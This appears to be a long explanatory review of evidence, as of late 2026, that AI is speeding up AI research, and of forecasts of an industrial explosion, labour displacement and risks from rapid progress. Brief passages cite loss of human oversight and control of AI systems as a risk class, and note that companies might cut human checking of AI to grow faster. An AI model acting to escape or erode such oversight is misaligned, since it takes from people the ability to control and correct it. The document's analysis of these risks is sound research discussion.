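If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

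Model capabilities depend on both software and training compute. Since training compute grew no faster than before, software progress had to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three, to double the overall pace. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the software factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates today's labour speedup at about 10 times, as if each researcher did ten days of work per day. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

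This estimate depends heavily on Tadepalli's point about experiments. Suppose software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. By Tadepalli's formula, that takes about 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times if compute rises in proportion to labour.

The agreement with staff reports is also weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet they believed that AI was making them faster. The 19% figure is out of date because the trial tested the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, but the gap between perception and measurement remains a reason for caution. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and found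 that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its problems included a small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Some informed outsiders had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted that AI would speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had written that better data could settle how large the productivity gain really was, and that he would expect advanced AI substantially sooner if the gain turned out to be much higher than he thought.

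### What the companies report

Companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic it was over 80% by June 2026 and over 90% by November. This share reflects how widely the company uses AI, but it is a poor measure of research speed. AI may write code that nobody would have bothered to write, and a team that tests more ideas does not necessarily find more good ones. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer the productivity gain from growth in Anthropic's code output, and reports that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

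In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It separates research on which AI collaborates with people from research that AI leads with only high-level human supervision. The share that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

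That is a steep rise, but Claude's share of the work does not translate directly into speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. But this assumes that later tasks will be as easy to automate as earlier ones, and the tasks that people keep longest are likely to be the ones AI does worst.

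According to OpenAI's September 2026 report on its researchers, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August (chart reproduced in Willison, 2026). Willison's best guess is that the jump in late July came when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably spend more on tools they find useful, but the chart doesn't measure how much more they discovered.

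Google DeepMind's figures show why none of these measures of use is enough to establish that AI progress has sped up. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment. AI also wrote most of the code at Anthropic, but there benchmark scores showed a clear acceleration.

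Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Google's practices may have changed since the October report. AI could also contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up, for example if its help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark because it rests on measurements.

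### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

The company changed its public position on this threshold within three months. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up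 of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic has therefore confirmed that it expects a doubling, but not that one has already happened. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that one has.

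### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length means how long skilled people need to do the task, not how long the model works. METR's data cover a longer period than any company's internal data and include models from many developers.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the newer estimates show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tadepalli's figure of 131 days per doubling since 2023 equals about sevenfold a year, but it averages over a longer period.

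These rates lead to different projections. In June 2026, Anthropic cited METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. The table starts from 16 hours in mid-2026 and continues each trend for two years.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 170 hours (one month of full-time work) |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | about 760 hours (four to five months) |
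| 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 1,600 hours (nine to ten months) |

On any of these trends, AI systems in mid-2028 would succeed half the time at software tasks that now take a skilled person at least a month. Many AI research experiments take a month or less, so the projection is one reason to expect extensive automation by then, though it is weaker evidence about useful research than it seems.

The best models are now too capable for METR's test to measure precisely. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. This made the upper end of its estimated time horizon very uncertain, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant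 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The test tasks are also unusually tidy. They come with clear instructions, they don't depend on knowledge of a larger project, and a program can usually check the result. When METR gave an AI agent some of the real software tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Code that works can still be hard to maintain or badly suited to the rest of the project. Today's agents are much better, but the test still doesn't cover this kind of quality. It also doesn't cover deciding which experiment is worth doing, where a bad choice can waste a month of work.

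Finally, a 50% success rate may be of limited use to a research team. If people have to check every result to find the failures, checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. This is less of a problem when a computer can do the checking.

### A faster pace or an accelerating one?

After doubling, the pace of AI progress could stay at the new rate or fall again as the easy gains run out. The doubling leads to an intelligence explosion only if the pace keeps increasing, with each gain in capability speeding up progress further.

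Some causes of faster progress can operate only once. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the recent growth to developers rapidly increasing the compute they devote to reinforcement learning, which started from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of total compute, it can no longer grow faster than the total, so the essay predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

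A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The combined rate rose mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, rather than because of a feedback loop. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic about tenfold.

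The model by Cunningham and colleagues quantifies the difference between a step and an explosion. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise in the Epoch index adds 9% to research productivity, while self-sustaining acceleration needs 15%. The feedback strength is therefore about 0.59, below the threshold of 1.

Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. In the growth model, if human research effort and compute grow steadily and the feedback strength, f, stays constant, software progress settles at 1/(1 − f) times its pace without feedback. That is about 2.4 times for f = 0.59, 5 times for f = 0.8 and 10 times for f = 0.9. Only at f = 1 would the pace keep rising. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that never becomes explosive. It is equally compatible with one approaching the threshold, since Cunningham and colleagues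 found that the 9% had been rising.

Two of the economists on that paper work with METR, and in a note on it METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain number is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. METR does not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

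A single year of faster progress cannot distinguish these cases, but the next year will be more informative. If the feedback is weak, the pace multiplier should level off near its present value or fall. If the loop is close to the threshold, the multiplier should keep climbing. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that nothing interrupts the trend, and there are too few measurements so far to establish the trend.

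### Forecasts of timing

Forecasters who have seen much the same public evidence still disagree by more than a decade. According to the newsletter issue *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reviewed hundreds of public sources and put the chance of recursive self-improvement happening before 2029 at 60%.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved to a similar view that autumn. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, from struggling with research problems to solving famous ones. This progress is strong evidence that AI can find ideas that had eluded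 experts for decades. It is weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, because testing an idea in mathematics doesn't require a cluster of chips, and a computer can check a finished proof.

Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, then about two years away. Erdil gave this estimate despite a median date of 2040 for full automation. The case for such late dates rests on obstacles that mathematics doesn't face, such as experiments that must wait for scarce chips and jobs in which nobody can check the result quickly. The steady trend in Google's capability index supports this case, while METR's findings at Anthropic count against it.

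## How quickly would technology and the economy change?

Faster progress in AI would change daily life only if AI also sped up other research, and if factories, hospitals and offices used the results. The second premise is that both could happen within a few years. AI would multiply the world's research effort, and robots and automated factories would then multiply its capacity to build things.

### A century in a decade

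In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. On that schedule, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

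MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will cause progress at this rate or faster. The decade of rapid progress would begin soon after AI systems together match the research output of all human researchers. They think this will probably happen within two decades and could happen much sooner.

Their calculation uses the same kind of equation as the model of AI software, but A now stands for the level of technology in the whole economy and E for all research effort, human and artificial. They set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, based on studies of US growth since 1930, so r is about 0.31. This is far below 1, so technology in general does not sustain its own acceleration, and the extra research effort has to come from AI.

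Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Multiplying that by 0.31 gives the growth rate of technology, 1.25% a year, where technology is measured by how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For technology to progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620, times its original level.

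No country could recruit that many people, but AI might supply the equivalent. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the amount of work AI systems could do was growing 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year while the hardware available to run models was growing 2.5-fold.

In the conservative case, training runs stop growing, there is no software feedback loop, and the other trends slow by about 30%. Research effort from AI still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, that produces roughly 300 years of progress in ten years. If AI can do nearly all the thinking that research involves, steady growth in the number of AIs doing research would therefore be enough to produce a century of progress in a decade, even without an intelligence explosion.

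But research also needs laboratories, equipment and people or robots to run the experiments. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a formula in which thinking has a weight of 70%, roughly the share of research spending that goes to labour. If the physical inputs don't grow, thinking must grow about 43% faster to keep up the pace. As a margin of safety, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in AI research effort, which is still far below a ten-million-fold increase. They add that AI could plan each experiment in great detail, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

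The weakness of this allowance is that the formula lets thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. They also try a version, suggested by Trammell, in which researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel and progress rises only with the logarithm of their number. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast as today, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that after allowing for this, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

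MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine made no progress.

### The industrial explosion

New designs have little effect until somebody builds them. Today, a company that builds a second factory also needs a second workforce, so the supply of workers limits how fast production can grow. An industrial explosion could begin once AI and robots can do nearly all the work of making things, including mining the materials, building the power plants and assembling more robots. Production could then grow without waiting for more people.

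In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and automated factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Atom-by-atom manufacturing does not yet exist in any general form.

Doubling times make it easier to compare growth rates. At a growth rate of g per year, an economy doubles in ln(2)/ln(1 + g) years.

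| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Growth has sped up dramatically twice before. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives doubling times of about a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industrial society. Another large jump would have precedents, but two are little basis for predicting a third.

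In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses official US records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow. These input-output tables show, for instance, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder assumes that robots and chips replace human workers, then calculates how fast the industries could expand together if they reinvested their output.

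The physical output of an automated economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The present economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, and extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

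Robots don't need to be especially cheap for this to work. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Growth would not slow much even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, because they make up a small fraction of total output. The calculation also assumes no new technology.

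A simpler estimate comes from how long factories take to build, which is about one to three years for high-tech plants. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and used three quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Fruit flies show that much faster growth is physically possible. They have brains, limbs and digestive systems, and can double their total mass in less than a week. But nobody knows how to build a machine that does the same.

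Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double the first time, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. At first, physical goods would become more expensive as investors outbid other buyers for machinery, and factories might even hire more people.

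Denain and Rivière (2026) examine this early stage in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The number had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so the trend may not last. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

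The tightest constraint on parts is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If the rate reached 10 million and then doubled every year, the total number of humanoids would reach one billion in about 2037. This schedule assumes human engineers and factory workers, so robots that build robots could shorten it.

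Raw materials would become a problem much later. Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would barely slow growth, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

These estimates of how quickly an automated economy could copy itself assume that AI will be able to run one, which input-output tables cannot establish. Binder assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely and argues that such a system could also control robots, but says that current AI systems are not close to this.

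### Weak links

Many growth economists expect much slower change, even if AI becomes extremely capable. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue for this view in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using a model where every product depends on many essential tasks. Output is then limited by the tasks that improve most slowly, which economists call weak links.

In this model, suppose that AI does some set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of:

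(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here the inputs are tasks, so σ measures how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set it to 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at that value infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 1%. They estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up about a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by about 18%. If σ were 0.5 instead, the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

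By the same formula, if thinking makes up 70% of the cost of research and σ is 0.3, unlimited thinking in a fixed set of laboratories would raise effective research effort only 1.7-fold. A century of progress in a decade requires a roughly 600-fold increase. With σ at 0.75, effort would rise 37-fold. The figure of 0.3 describes tasks across the economy and may be too low for research. But unless it is much too low, technology could not advance that fast for long without many more laboratories and robots to run experiments in them.

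History gives the weak-link argument some support. As Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts, an ordinary desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Automation kept that growth going without speeding it up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in US private business would have disappeared.

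They then simulate the future in a model where automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As with Chalmers's speed explosion, the infinity is a sign that the model eventually breaks down, but its results for the decades before that are informative. Even in the faster case, growth in the 2030s is far below a doubling every year.

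The historical estimates are fragile because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

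Critics also object to the model's structure. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate feedback loop for AI research and no digital workers who could multiply faster than people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario in the version of the paper it discusses reaches 13%.

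Binder instead replies that workers can change jobs. If people still have to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can help with it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating 95% of the economy raises output only about 3.6-fold, largely because the formula keeps everyone in their present jobs. The 18% gain from automating all cognitive work also assumes that nobody changes jobs.

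Another difference is that economists measure GDP, while forecasters of an industrial explosion measure physical output. When a product becomes very cheap, it usually makes up a smaller share of spending, so a vast increase in the number of machines could raise measured GDP by much less. People would spend more of their income on whatever remained scarce, such as childcare or live music. Binder therefore makes no GDP forecast. Physical output is the better measure for some purposes, such as estimating how many drones a country can build.

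The last weak link may be checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the execution, the 1% that is human oversight would hold back growth. This limit would last only as long as people insisted on that oversight, and a company or country in a hurry could remove it by checking less.

### How fast would people adopt it?

Organisations take time to make good use of a technology even after it works. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will likewise unfold over decades.

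"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which a technology changes the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users learn what those products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. A later guide to the paper does not predict that AI capabilities will stop improving. It argues that AI systems cannot remove most of these limits by improving their own design, because the limits lie outside the systems. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious.

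Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users used them. Use rose sharply after the company released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically when a question needed one. This supports their distinction between a capability and a product, but it also shows that a better product can change the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people almost at once.

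Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the argument for slow change also assumes each advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. That assumption would hold if AI needed feedback from real use to improve. It would hold less well if a system that became superhuman at coding also acquired general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work quickly.

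Binder argues that the arrival of AI able to do whole jobs would be more like an influx of skilled workers than the spread of cars or trains. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors, but an employer can give a new worker the previous worker's tasks, tools and instructions. Binder expects the ordinary lag in adoption to delay an industrial explosion, perhaps by a few years, but not to stop it. Regulation would slow it further. Binder thinks governments would find it very hard to prevent an explosion entirely, because any country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than those that did not.

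If rules and habits delay adoption for five years and then give way, society has five more years to prepare, but the change is just as abrupt when it comes. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change requires barriers to keep slowing adoption, one after another, for decades. That is plausible for hospitals and courts, but less so for software companies, arms manufacturers or new factories with no existing workforce.

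Slow adoption also provides only partial protection. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone with AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could attack the financial system long before the same AI made hospitals or construction companies much more productive.

### The uneven picture in late 2026

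So far, AI has changed some fields far faster than others, and mathematics has changed the most. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The next month, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch.

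AI can shorten the search for a drug, but medicine is still moving at its usual speed because doctors have to wait to see whether patients get better. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

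The effect is hard to see in the economy as a whole. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, near the low end of its growth rates over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

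The productivity figure covers a single year and fits two explanations. AI may not be adding much yet, or companies may be in the early part of what economists call a productivity J-curve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes this curve in its survey of growth research. Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganising and training, and most of that investment isn't counted as output in the statistics. Measured productivity stays flat or dips, then rises once the changes start to raise output.

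The adoption figure is better evidence about speed. About four years after the release of ChatGPT, three quarters of US businesses still did not use AI. AI has spread much faster than electricity did, but far too slowly to produce a decade's worth of economic change in a year. This is evidence against the idea that companies adopt AI as soon as it is useful. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do a whole job without supervision, because no business has yet had the chance to adopt that.

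### Jobs and wages

Automation can raise or lower a worker's pay, depending on how much of the job it takes over. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains this with weak links. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, so when machines speed it up, the remaining tasks become more valuable. But if AI does every task in a job, as a self-driving car might for a taxi driver, wages in that job fall.

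The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares a future in which human thinking stays essential with one in which it doesn't. In the first, people remain the scarce input, and workers keep a large share of national income. In the second, physical capital such as factories and machines becomes the scarce input, and nearly all income eventually goes to its owners. In both, AI becomes so abundant that the share of income paid for AI services falls toward zero.

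Total pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the share halved while the economy tripled, total pay would rise by half. But if the share halved in five years while the economy grew by only 20%, total pay would fall by 40%, even if rapid growth came later. Whether workers gain or lose in the meantime therefore depends on which comes first, rapid growth or the fall in their share.

There is some reason to expect AI to displace workers before most of the economic gains arrive. A company can start using new software within weeks, but Binder estimates that an automated economy would need several years to double its output for the first time. Jones and Tonetti calculate that automating all cognitive work would displace people whose pay makes up a third of the economy, but would raise total output by only 18% until those people found other work. Output would rise further as they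 moved into tasks that AI could not do, so slow retraining would hold back growth as well as harm the workers.

The faster automation displaces workers, the more of them are between occupations at once. Suppose it displaces 2% of workers each year, and each of them needs two years to retrain and find a new job. About 4% of the workforce would then be between occupations at any given time. If displacement happened ten times as fast, the figure would be about 40%, more than any existing training or benefit system could support. Many people would take the first available job instead of retraining, which would push down wages in the occupations that AI had not yet automated.

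Past shifts of this size took generations. Farming employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and about one in fifty in 2000. Much of the adjustment happened when farmers' children chose other careers, so many people never had to retrain. If the same shift took ten years, most of the adjustment would fall on people in mid-career.

Nothing on that scale was happening by late 2026, although people starting their careers showed signs of being under pressure. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The cause is uncertain, because Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in November.

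Retraining also helps only if the new job lasts. An office worker who lost a job to AI might spend two years learning to install electrical equipment, a skill that would be in high demand during an industrial boom. If robots could do that work five years later, the worker would have to start again. In a slower transition, one round of training could last the rest of a career.

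## Why is the speed itself a danger?

The third premise concerns the danger of many dangerous technologies arriving before people have had time to prepare for them. This adds to the danger that some of these technologies would pose however slowly they arrived. For example, an engineered virus that could kill most of humanity would be as deadly in 2126 as in 2036.

A forum post, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, uses pathogens as an example. Even without AI, people will probably learn how to make extinction-level pathogens within a hundred years. If AI packs that century of progress into a decade, they will know how by 2036. The risk in 2036 might then be no greater than it would have been in 2126 without AI, but people would have far less time to identify the risks and make policy before the dangerous period began.

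Getting through a dangerous period quickly could also be an advantage. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk builds up while society stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals and poor defences. Transition risk comes with each new step, such as the invention of a weapon.

Faster progress raises the total risk of catastrophe only if haste makes each step more dangerous, and by enough to outweigh the benefit of leaving dangerous conditions sooner. Suppose a dangerous condition carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Over 50 years, the total chance is about 40%. If faster progress ends the condition after five years, the total is only about 5%. Now suppose the danger comes instead from 20 inventions, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is about 18% whether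 they arrive over a century or a decade. But if haste made people handle each invention worse, raising the chance per invention to 3%, the total would be about 46%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast progress creates problems of its own because human decisions would struggle to keep up. People would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed. A tenfold acceleration would be like living through a century of ordinary technological change while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They accept that if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster, and they do not claim that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress.

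Chan and colleagues group the added risks of an intelligence explosion into three classes. AI capabilities could outgrow society's capacity to steer and adapt to them, people could lose oversight and control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. Several mechanisms could produce these results, and each has a different remedy.

### Fixed response times

A government may need 18 months to draft a rule, consult on it and bring it into force. If AI advanced at 10 times today's pace, it would make what we now consider 15 years of progress in that time. The finished rule would be about as out of date as one drafted in 2011, the year Apple released Siri, and brought into force in 2026. Over a four-year term of office, AI would make 40 years of progress.

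Having less time can also change what people decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different course, "filled with far more risks".

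Some institutions have fallen behind changes much slower than an intelligence explosion. Scientists use the website arXiv to share papers before peer review, and volunteers screen what they submit. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

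On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month across all subjects, including rejected ones, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. Avasthi (2026) objects in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, not on how much science people are doing. This is a real drawback, but as long as a fixed number of people do the screening, the alternative is to screen each paper less carefully. Choosing between limiting submissions and screening them less carefully would be harder for an institution that approves medicines or weapons.

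Governments can respond faster if they make decisions in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures now and activating them as evidence of benefits and risks comes in. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger for action, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without a trigger, each advance might seem too small to justify acting. Prepared measures could take effect in days, but they would only address dangers that somebody had foreseen.

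The 15-year figure also overstates the problem for some regulators. A regulator of hospital equipment, for example, has to keep up only with what hospitals adopt. The time pressure is greatest for rules about the newest AI systems and what people can do with them immediately, such as attacking computer networks.

### Threats that speed up more than defences

AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Chan and colleagues use this example to show how AI could speed up a threat more than the protection against it, even if it helped the researchers on both sides equally.

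Faster research can cause a threat to arrive before the defence against it if manufacture and distribution do not speed up too. Suppose that, at today's pace, a new pathogen is ten years of research away, and a vaccine against it needs eight years of research and one more year for manufacture and distribution. The vaccine is ready after nine years, a year before the pathogen. If AI makes all research ten times as fast but manufacture and distribution still take a year, the pathogen arrives after one year and the vaccine after 1.8 years, almost ten months too late.

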